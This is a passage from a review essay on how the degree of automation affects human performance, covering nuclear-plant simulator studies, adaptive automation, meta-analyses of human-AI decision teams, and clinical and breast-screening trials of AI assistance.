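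In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then looked for the trade-off in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room and behaviour of a whole nuclear plant. Eight licensed crews of three used a computerised procedure system under four conditions, from manual operation to high automation.

Each crew began by testing the plant's pressure relief system, opening and closing 16 small valves over about half an hour. One of these small valves failed and left a larger relief valve stuck open, so the automated procedure could not continue. The right response was to close a separate block valve. The researchers then added another problem, such as a leak or an electrical fault, which brought the relief system back into use. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, and the stuck valve caused problems again.

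More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the failure, and it did not reduce their workload. Their situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying findings from simple tasks to complex work.

### How well the challenge stands up

Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. Their most important was that the fault was in a valve, and the computerised procedure system never gave wrong advice or suddenly became unavailable. A tool that helps people manage faults might well be more useful when it does more, as long as the tool itself works.

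The objection is right that this was not the classic test of the lumberjack effect, but the failure was realistic. Automation often works as designed while a sensor or other equipment fails, and at least one other defender of the lumberjack effect accepts that the valve failure was representative. Experimenters seldom use this kind of failure. For example, only two of 164 studies of automated driving did. The experiment therefore tests a kind of failure that matters in real plants, but it cannot show what happens when a system confidently recommends the wrong step, which may be the more important failure for AI.

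Wickens and colleagues also object to the measure of situation awareness, and on this point they have the better argument. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight plant measurements were, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. By the end of the scenario, the operator may also have worked out things that were unclear when a decision was needed. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that nobody has properly validated a measure of situation awareness for controlling this kind of plant, and that the 2014 meta-analysis itself accepted indirect measures, such as errors. These are fair criticisms of the earlier evidence, but they do not make the new measure a good one, so the apparent improvement in situation awareness should be given little weight.

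The sample was also small. Each crew worked under all four conditions, which removes some of the variation between crews, but an experiment with eight crews can still miss a moderate effect. In their response, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The larger analysis had a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, but found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This makes a large effect unlikely in that setting, though a smaller one could still matter in a nuclear plant.

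Sample size is a bigger problem for some of the other studies that critics cite against the lumberjack effect. One experiment with unmanned aircraft had only six participants, and another had three at each level of automation. Both found signs that high automation made performance worse, and although neither result was statistically significant, studies that small are poor evidence that the effect is absent.

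Operators in the nuclear simulator reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues think these reports deserved more weight. The reports could reflect a dislike of unfamiliar equipment, and the crews' measured performance did not decline. But experienced operators may notice that they are close to their limits before they make a mistake, so their reports are a reason to test harder scenarios.

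The fifth objection is that the experiment did not measure routine performance. It therefore could not show whether more automation helped while everything was working, which is half of the proposed trade-off.

It is hard to tell whether skill or realism explains the difference from the student experiments, because the nuclear study changed both at once. It used expert crews instead of individual students, a familiar plant and long procedures. Defenders of the lumberjack effect point out that people are less likely to lose track of the situation when working through a checklist than when controlling something continuously, especially if another task competes for their attention. However, Jamieson and Skraaning's crews also had several developing problems to handle, so they were not just following a list. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based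 Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, gave participants a second task alongside an automated emergency procedure, but focused on workload and trust.

*Novices as Models of Expert Operators* compares the workload of students and expert operators across three nuclear simulator studies, one with 71 students and the others with 18 and 30 experts. The students and the 18 experts used the same simulator, but the experts were on average about 25 years older, so a difference between the groups could come from age as well as training. People who find a task equally demanding also may not be equally good at recovering when something goes wrong.

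The lumberjack effect is fairly well supported for people with little training doing unfamiliar tasks. The nuclear study is good evidence that experts do not always show the effect, but only weak evidence that they generally don't. Accident reports show experienced crews struggling to take over from automation, but they cannot show how the same crews would have done with less automation.

### Changing the amount of automation during the work

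All these experiments compared fixed arrangements. In adaptive automation, the system takes on more or less of the job as conditions change, for example by taking over routine monitoring when the operator is overloaded and handing it back later. In *adaptable* automation, the operator decides when to make the change. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* also considers a shared version, in which the person and the computer each suggest changes for the other to approve.

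In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) varied the level of automation and when it was active. According to a later review, performance on the main task depended mostly on the level, but periods of adaptive automation helped people do better on a second monitoring task. People seem to have used the attention that automation freed on this second task.

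That review, by Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, is a meta-analysis of 35 studies published from 2000 to 2025. It measures effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation. Compared with fixed automation or manual control, adaptive automation produced these average improvements:

| Outcome | Average improvement (*g*) | 95 per cent confidence interval |
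|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

These are useful gains, but the figures are rough. All three intervals have exactly the same width, although researchers measured some outcomes more often or more consistently than others. "Safety" mostly means situation awareness or the response to a simulated failure, because the laboratory studies seldom had accident rates. A larger problem is that an adaptive system may beat manual control simply because some automation is better than none. To show that the switching itself helps, researchers have to compare the adaptive system with a good fixed arrangement.

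The gains also depended on what triggered the switch. Johnson found the largest benefits when the system responded to the operator's state, such as signs of overload, and somewhat smaller ones when it responded to an event, such as an alarm. The benefits were smallest and least consistent when it responded to a drop in the operator's performance. Some operators in these last studies felt more tired and anxious, perhaps because the machine took over just as they were trying to correct a mistake. Operators trusted a system less when it changed modes often or for no clear reason, and they did better when the display showed who was in control and why.

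In an experiment based on work like air traffic control, people coped better when the system handed information gathering or actions back and forth with them than when it did the same with analysis and decisions. Someone who takes over a half-finished decision has to reconstruct the reasoning behind it, whereas the next step in a simple action is usually clear.

Adaptive automation might also slow the loss of skill, since people still do the whole job some of the time. However, none of the 35 studies measured skills over the long term, and only two asked people to work manually afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline.

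### From conventional automation to AI

A machine-learning program can also determine when to switch control, as one did between the human and AI drivers in the simulation that Kargarnovin and colleagues reviewed. Its success there is encouraging for adaptive control, but it had a clear safety rule to enforce, whereas a grid operator often has to weigh one risk against another.

Mussi and colleagues describe AI assistants for power grids that would recommend remedies. This would automate the choice of action, and the 2014 meta-analysis suggests that people are most likely to lose track of the situation when that step is automated. Mussi and colleagues note that current AI methods can take account of human preferences but are not designed to keep people engaged or performing at their best. They also report that reinforcement learning works less well on large networks. A trial on a small simulated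 grid could therefore make such an assistant look more capable than it would be on a national one.

The older experiments may apply to AI better than critics of the lumberjack effect would expect. In most laboratory studies, the automation fails at random and for no visible reason, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when. Experienced pilots and plant operators usually learn when conventional automation is likely to fail, for example that a certain instrument is unreliable in icy weather. If an AI system's errors follow no pattern that its users can recognise, even experts may be in much the same position as the laboratory participants. A system that reliably indicated when it was unsure would reduce this problem.

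Developers can also give an AI an unfair advantage by training it in the same simulator used to test it. The system may learn to rely on the simulator's simplifications, such as sensors that never drift or failures that always begin the same way, and then do worse in a real control room. A fair trial would include failures that neither the AI nor the operators had encountered before. It would also vary the AI's authority while keeping its accuracy the same, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a better result came from the division of work or from a better model.

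### What a simulator can measure

Simulators are good for testing whether automation changes how crews respond, because researchers can put several crews through the same emergency and change only the amount of automation. They can also study failures that would be too dangerous to create in a working plant. But researchers decide when the automation fails, so the experiment cannot show how often it would fail in real operation.

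That missing number can decide whether more automation is a good idea. Suppose, as an illustration, that extra automation prevents five serious mistakes in every 10,000 hours of normal work, but makes people fail to recover from an extra 10 per cent of breakdowns. Suppose also that each mistake and each failed recovery does the same harm. If the automation breaks down ten times in 10,000 hours, the extra automation prevents five mistakes and causes one failed recovery, so it is worth having. If it breaks down 100 times, it causes ten failed recoveries and does more harm than good. The two effects balance at 50 breakdowns, or one every 200 hours.

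A simulator can help estimate the first two figures in this calculation, but the breakdown rate has to come from experience in service. The figures also affect one another. A more reliable system breaks down less often, but people may watch it less closely and recover less well when a breakdown occurs.

Simulators can also make people look more alert than they would be at work. Researchers usually include several failures in one session to collect more data. People often miss the first failure but get better at catching later ones because they have learned to expect them. A pilot or plant operator may meet a particular failure only once in a career, so the response to the first failure is the most informative, but each participant can provide only one such response.

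## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

The simulator studies compared different amounts of automation, but they seldom measured how well the machine would have done on its own. Decision experiments can measure this. Researchers take a set of cases with known answers, such as X-rays from patients whose diagnosis doctors later confirmed. They record how well people do alone, how well an AI does alone, and how well people do when they can see the AI's output. The AI's own score shows how well the task would be done if the AI did all of it, and the joint score shows how well it is done when a person keeps the final say.

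### Results from 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many tested several versions of a task, so the meta-analysis contains 370 effect sizes.

The researchers used Hedges' *g* to put these different tasks on one scale, as Johnson did for adaptive automation. If participants' scores typically vary by ten percentage points around the average, a *g* of 0.5 means a five-point difference between average scores.

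The test for augmentation was whether people with AI did better than people alone. The test for synergy was harder because people with AI also had to do better than the AI alone.

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all experiments | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
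| Synergy where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Synergy when choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy when creating something, such as text | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means that the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people working alone, so AI advice usually helped the person who received it. But on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the loss came from tasks where the AI was better than the person. In those experiments, people improved a good deal by using the AI but still scored lower than the AI alone.

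In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The negative average therefore mainly reflects how people perform when they accept or reject advice, and provides little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average synergy was +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain.

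Results also varied greatly between experiments, so −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular hospital or control room. The participants included doctors, students and online workers paid by the task, and some experiments measured accuracy on as few as 15 images. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, and cooperation may help most with these.

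Two features that designers often add, an explanation of the AI's answer and a statement of its confidence, made no significant difference on average.

In one study in the meta-analysis, participants used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time, but working with the AI beat either alone on only one of the two tasks described here. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and people with the AI 69 per cent, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. That fits both results, although the experiments did not test it directly.

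### When a human check raises accuracy

Whether a check helps depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *b* the chance that a person corrects a wrong output, and *h* the chance that a person spoils a right one. The AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the person leaves a fraction 1 − *h* of those answers alone. It is wrong in a share 1 − *a*, and the person corrects a fraction *b* of those. The accuracy of the two together is therefore

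*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*b*.

This is higher than *a* only if (1 − *a*)*b* is greater than *ah*, or in other words if

*b*/*h* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The right-hand side is the number of correct answers the AI gives for each wrong one. As the AI becomes more accurate, a person has more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one and fewer chances to correct a mistake.

| AI accuracy | *b* must exceed *h* by a factor of | Highest tolerable *h* if *b* is 0.5 |
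|---|---|---|
| 73% | 2.7 | 18.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.05% |

If an AI with 99 per cent accuracy handles 10,000 cases, it makes 100 mistakes. A person who checks its answers and catches half of those mistakes prevents 50. But if the same person wrongly changes 1 per cent of the 9,900 correct answers, that adds 99 mistakes, so the check raises the total from 100 to 149.

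The formula also implies that people corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors in the bird task, even if they never spoiled a right answer. Accuracy in that task rose from 73 per cent for the AI alone to 90 per cent for the two together. In the hotel review task, people must have spoiled at least 5 per cent of the AI's right answers, and more if they corrected any wrong ones.

Someone who accepts everything the AI proposes has a *b* and an *h* of zero, so joint accuracy equals the AI's. Their review still takes time and can give the false impression that somebody is checking.

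### When some errors do more harm than others

The formula counts every mistake equally, which safety-critical industries seldom do. Let *C*₁ be the average harm from the AI errors that a person corrects, and *C*₂ the average harm from the errors that a person introduces. The check now reduces total harm if

*b*/*h* > [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × (*C*₂/*C*₁).

Suppose an AI reads mammograms with 99 per cent accuracy, its errors are all missed cancers, and a radiologist who wrongly overrules it causes only needless recalls. If both kinds of error were equally harmful, the radiologist would do more good than harm only if the share of the AI's errors they corrected was more than 99 times the share of its correct results they wrongly overruled. If a missed cancer does 20 times as much harm as a needless recall, that ratio falls to about 5. A radiologist who catches half the missed cancers could then wrongly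 overrule up to about 10 per cent of the correct results and still do more good than harm.

The check is much harder to justify if the errors are reversed, so that the AI's mistakes are needless recalls and the radiologist's are dismissals of cancers the AI had correctly flagged. The required ratio is then 1,980, so a radiologist who corrects half the AI's errors could wrongly dismiss no more than about one correct result in 4,000.

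A rule can therefore treat the two directions differently, for example by letting a radiologist add a recall alone but requiring a colleague's agreement to cancel one. California similarly requires health insurers to get a doctor's signature for denials but not for approvals.

Checking also takes time that the reviewer could spend treating patients or watching another part of the plant. A check that prevents slightly more harm than it causes may still be a poor use of a scarce specialist's time.

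### Radiologists and doctors with AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied professionals instead of online workers. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI model's predictions. The AI separated patients with and without disease better than 78 per cent of the radiologists did, yet access to its predictions did not raise their average accuracy. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk about the experiment by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran it.

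In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring explains that the radiologists moved their assessments towards the AI's predictions, but by too little. They also treated those predictions as new evidence, although the AI had often based them on the same features of the image that the radiologists had seen. If both had picked up the same faint shadow, the radiologist in effect counted it twice. According to Rajpurkar, the AI's advice helped most when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was uncertain. These effects can cancel out in an average.

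Early trials of chatbots built on large language models had a similar result. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to use either conventional reference sources alone or those sources plus a language model. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that chance could explain, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

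Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, suspected that the problem was how doctors used the model. They reused the cases and scoring from the earlier trial, but instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its reasoning with the doctor's, and point out where they disagreed. Of the 70 doctors, 27 received the AI's opinion first, and the other 43 wrote down their own answers before consulting it.

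In the preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), doctors scored 85 per cent when the AI went first and 82 per cent when it went second, compared with 75 per cent for doctors without AI. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant overall, although doctors scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent across only 30 answers, and this was not significantly different from the scores of doctors who used it.

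The trial is good evidence that doctors can benefit from a language model, but weaker evidence that the special design caused the benefit, because no group used an ordinary chatbot. When the AI went second, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Doctors working with the AI did not score higher on average than the AI alone, whichever went first.

More recent experiments used harder cases. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that combines several language models to recognise and manage rare diseases. They compared it with 23 doctors, and counted a rare case as a success only if every step was right, from suspecting a rare disease to predicting the outcome. The AI alone succeeded in 21.3 per cent of these cases, doctors with the AI in 10.0 per cent, and doctors alone in 0.8 per cent. The doctors had committed to an answer before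 they saw the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds.

Chen and colleagues also found that when doctors had to decide whether a patient might have a rare disease, the AI's advice corrected 49.8 per cent of their wrong answers and made 7.3 per cent of their right answers wrong. The ratio of these rates is 6.8. By the override formula, with the roles of doctor and AI reversed, advice like this raises a doctor's accuracy as long as the doctor is right less than about 87 per cent of the time.

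In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), an AI gave the right condition as its first answer in 57 per cent of 82 difficult hormone cases. Five junior specialists who reviewed its answers after making their own diagnoses scored between 48 and 56 per cent, all below the AI. Another six doctors, who had the AI's help from the start, varied more, scoring between 45 and 62 per cent, and some of them beat the AI. A senior specialist working alone scored highest, at 66 per cent, but with only one such specialist and 82 cases, the lead over the AI could be due to chance.

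### Doctors given wrong advice

A safety check matters most when the AI is wrong, but average scores don't show what happens then. Researchers can test those cases by planting errors in the AI's output.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

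Experience therefore gave some, but far from complete, protection against automation bias. The gap somewhat overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions may have raised readers' accuracy when the AI was right. Even so, a reader who gives the right rating only one time in five when the AI is wrong is a weak safeguard against its errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group received sound advice on every case, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Doctors in the first group had an average reasoning score of 84.9 per cent, and their leading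 diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases. In the second group, the figures were 73.3 and 76.1 per cent.

These figures allow a rough estimate of *b* and *h*. If the second group did as well as the first on its three sound cases, it must have reached the right diagnosis in about 60 per cent of the cases with wrong advice. The first group got 9.5 per cent of its diagnoses wrong despite sound advice. The ratio of these two rates is about 6.5, so doctors who behaved like this would improve on an AI only if the AI was less than about 87 per cent accurate.

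The estimate assumes that the leading diagnosis in the sound advice was always correct. It also applies to doctors who were free to ignore the AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted it, so the group was partly protected from its errors because some doctors did not consult it.

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5 per cent of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40 per cent when it did not. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem.

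Warnings about a chatbot's reliability can help doctors who use its advice. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the advice (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

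People can also benefit from advice that is worse than their own judgement. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked 228 critical care doctors to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Five experts had rated the possible treatments beforehand. Following the AI's recommendation every time would have produced the best treatment in only 31.8 per cent of decisions. Doctors alone chose it 47.1 per cent of the time, and those who saw the recommendation chose it 56.3 per cent.

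The improvement over unaided doctors was not statistically significant, but the gap between the doctors and the advice they received was large. When the recommendation was poor, many chose a treatment one step away from it, such as a slightly different amount of fluid. Some said the AI made them think harder about the patient. Advice that offered several options, or listed options to avoid, worked worse than a single recommendation, so vaguer advice may not automatically protect a doctor's judgement.

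The trials with planted errors differ from ordinary practice. In the two ChatGPT trials, the doctors given flawed advice received it in half their cases, far more often than a hospital would accept. Doctors who see an error only once a month might be less alert than the participants were, or they might know the system well enough to catch the error.

### Pooled results for clinicians

Meta-analyses of clinicians who use language models still rest on few studies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that met their criteria. In the two that gave comparable scores for diagnosis and treatment decisions, AI help added an average of 4.88 percentage points. A new study's result would probably fall between −32 and +41 points, so the average is almost no use for predicting the effect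 at another hospital. AI saved no time overall. It improved the quality of clinical documents, but about 26 to 36 per cent contained factual errors. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform it.

Bokov and colleagues summarise a second meta-analysis from 2026, which also found that language models help clinicians on average. The results varied by model and type of case, and there was a substantial risk of publication bias.

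The evidence from medical imaging is larger and more favourable. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies in which radiologists or other doctors read cancer scans with and without AI, and pooled 23 of them. With AI, readers found 79 per cent of cancers, compared with 67 per cent without it, and correctly cleared 87 per cent of cancer-free scans, compared with 82 per cent. Readers did not find more cancers simply by flagging more scans, since that would have lowered the second figure.

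Half of the 34 studies had possible sources of bias, and the median number of readers was between five and six. In many studies, a third or more of the scans showed cancer, compared with less than 1 per cent in screening. Readers who expect to find cancer may search more carefully. The review excluded studies that only compared AI with clinicians, so it provides evidence of augmentation but cannot be used to test for synergy.

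### Feedback and practice

Most participants in these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed all 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

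Synergy averaged +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither average differed reliably from zero, and the evidence that they differed from each other was tentative. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with averages of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation may simply make an answer more convincing until people have seen how often such explanations are wrong.

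This reasonably challenges a pessimistic reading of the original result but does not overturn it. None of the studies randomly assigned who received feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The +0.30 figure is also based on only 24 effect sizes.

Feedback would be hard to reproduce in some safety-critical work. A radiologist who clears a scan may not learn for years that it showed an early cancer, and a nuclear operator may never find out whether a different response would have worked better. Berger and colleagues warn that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning. Training on old cases with known outcomes could provide some of the missing feedback.

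People could also get worse at checking an AI's output the longer they use it. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials accounted for how behaviour changes as people keep using a system. Users may learn when to rely on it, but they may also start accepting everything or ignoring its alerts. To separate these possibilities, Wang and Baiocchi propose introducing and withdrawing the AI at different times for different people. Withdrawing it would also show whether users' skills had faded.

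### Errors that do not overlap

A second opinion can catch a mistake only if it doesn't repeat it. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary hospital that compares its doctors with a language model on 1,000 cases. Only the doctor is wrong in 8 per cent of cases, only the model in 6 per cent, and both in 1.5 per cent, so the total error rate is 9.5 per cent for the doctors and 7.5 per cent for the model.

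If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7 per cent of cases (9.5 per cent of 7.5 per cent). The actual figure is 1.5 per cent, about twice as high. Even so, if the hospital could settle every disagreement correctly, only these shared errors would remain, and its error rate would be far below that of either alone. To approach that rate, it would have to send the cases where the two disagree, about 14 per cent of the total, to someone else. Amoei and colleagues recommend an independent second clinician, because the benefit of two opinions would disappear if either party simply gave way to the other.

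Empirical evidence on whether people and AI make the same errors is mixed. Amoei and colleagues cite a study by Zöller and colleagues of 2,133 written cases, in which doctors' errors differed more from language models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another. This is a reason to keep a person involved instead of adding another model. But they also cite a mammography study in which the cancers that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI.

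A doctor and an AI can stop giving independent opinions once one has seen the other's answer. In their trial, Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case by itself before considering the doctor's answer. In a sample of cases, the AI's answer nevertheless included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it went second, compared with 3 per cent when it went first. An AI that has seen the doctor's answer may therefore agree because of that answer rather than its own analysis. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should record both before either party sees the other's.

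A fixed formula can combine the judgements of a person and an AI. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* describes a test in which researchers averaged an AI's probability with a senior doctor's stated confidence. Accuracy was 98.1 per cent, compared with 96.8 per cent for the senior doctors alone and about 97 per cent for the AI. In a test set of about 100 cases, that difference is roughly one case, so the result is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measure of how much it improves accuracy.

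### Sending only some cases to people

An AI's accuracy varies from case to case, and the override formula suggests using people where it is low. Suppose an AI is right 95 per cent of the time overall. It is confident in four-fifths of cases and right in 99 per cent of those, but doubtful in the rest and right in only 79 per cent of them. A reviewer corrects half of its errors and wrongly changes 5 per cent of its right answers.

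| Arrangement | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI decides every case | 95.0% |
| A person reviews every case | 92.8% |
| A person reviews only the doubtful cases | 96.3% |

With these figures, reviewing a fifth of the cases gives better results than reviewing none, and reviewing all of them gives the worst results. The reviewer helps where the AI's accuracy is below about 91 per cent.

After the radiologist experiment, Rajpurkar proposed dividing the X-rays between the AI and radiologists. The AI would read those where its confidence was high, and radiologists would read the rest, seeing its advice only when they were unsure. Moehring likewise suggests automating decisions where the AI's confidence is high and moving human attention to harder cases. The gate-keeper designs in breast screening follow the same principle, and trials with real patients give better evidence about them than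 a reading experiment can.

The scheme works only if the AI's confidence reflects its accuracy. If the AI is confident when it makes some of its worst errors, nobody will review them. Designers can also use other signs to choose which cases people review. In the sepsis study, for example, the AI's recommendations looked better than the original doctors' treatment across 6,928 patient records, but this advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. A hospital could send such patients to a doctor regardless of the AI's confidence.

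The worked example also assumes that people correct half the errors in doubtful cases. People may find these cases hardest too, which would make the gain smaller. Reviewers could also lose skill, as Bainbridge feared, because they would seldom see ordinary cases.

### What better models change

AI has improved greatly since most of these experiments. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers studies up to June 2023, and the trials by Goh and Everett used GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. Bokov and colleagues compared eight current models' second opinions on difficult published cases and rated GPT-5.6 Sol the best on every measure.

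If researchers repeated the older experiments with the same people and today's models, the AI alone would do better than the people on more of the tasks, and those are the kinds of tasks where giving a person the final say lowered accuracy. The old results probably understate both how much current AI can help a doctor and how much accuracy a hospital loses by letting the doctor overrule it. This does not hold for every system, since the AI in the sepsis study was worse than doctors at the complex cases in late 2025.

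Gérard Cachon, a professor of operations at the Wharton School who took part in the same discussion as Moehring, argues that as AI improves, employers will also find it more expensive to motivate careful inspection, because a worker who rarely finds an error has little reason to look hard. The value of *b* would then fall while the ratio required by the formula rose. But people who defer more to the AI also overturn fewer of its right answers, so joint accuracy might approach the AI's own.

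Written cases probably overstate how well the AI would perform in practice, because someone has already examined the patient, decided which facts matter and typed them up. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of language models have used fixed texts or structured tasks, while doctors gather information during the consultation. A doctor in the room may also know something the AI doesn't, such as how frightened or breathless the patient looks. Such knowledge would raise *b*, but few of these experiments could detect the increase.

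*b* is also difficult to measure when the AI is highly accurate. An AI that is right 99 per cent of the time makes only about ten errors in 1,000 cases. Researchers would need around 100 errors, and therefore about 10,000 cases with known answers, to estimate *b* to within about ten percentage points.

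## Clinical trials and follow-up studies

Trials in real care are scarce, although they include what written cases and stored scans leave out, such as the pressure of a working clinic and what happens to patients afterwards. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (Waldock, Guni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of AI tools that help clinicians predict a diagnosis, a risk or a response to treatment. Only 24 per cent involved prospective use, and 64 per cent reported technical measures such as accuracy but nothing about clinical work.

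Breast screening has much better evidence. Researchers there have tested AI in roles from an extra check on radiologists to clearing most scans alone.

### Language models in clinics

Language models have so far had limited roles in live trials. In 2025, the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI reported on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Only some of the clinicians had a tool called AI Consult, which checked their notes at set points in the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to look at a red warning before continuing, but they could reject its advice.

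Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they felt better afterwards. The reviewers worked from written records, so care could have looked better than it was if the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes. Both organisations also had an interest in a good result.

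In a randomised trial of about 2,000 patients at two Chinese medical centres, published in 2026, a chatbot questioned patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a summary for the specialist, who then examined them and made every decision. Consultations were about 29 per cent shorter for patients who had used the chatbot by themselves than for those who had not used it.

Other models only draft doctors' notes. In *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite evaluations at several sites that linked AI note-taking with less burnout and less after-hours paperwork. A doctor can correct a draft note before signing it, so these results have little bearing on whether a model should diagnose or prescribe alone.

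### A second look after the radiologists

In the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, the AI's only live role was to send a scan back for another human review after two radiologists had read it and decided not to recall the woman. It did so for 1,345 of 10,889 women. The reviewers recalled 55 of them, 11 of whom had cancer. The extra reviews increased the number of cancers found by 10.4 per cent, recalls by 11.3 per cent and reading work by 6 per cent.

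Human reviewers rejected 96 per cent of the AI's suggestions. De Vries and colleagues report that in just over half of those cases, earlier mammograms showed no notable change in the suspicious area. If the AI had been able to recall women by itself, the service would have recalled all 1,345 in addition to the roughly 490 it recalled anyway. The human check therefore prevented many needless recalls, at least at the sensitive setting the investigators had chosen. Most of the reviews took less than 30 seconds.

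The investigators also simulated a version in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader both judged a scan normal. Combined with the live extra check, this would have cut human readings by up to 31 per cent. But the first readers did not know that theirs might be the only human opinion, and knowing that could have made them more careful or led them to rely on the AI. Follow-up for cancers that both people and AI missed was not yet available.

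### The Swedish trial

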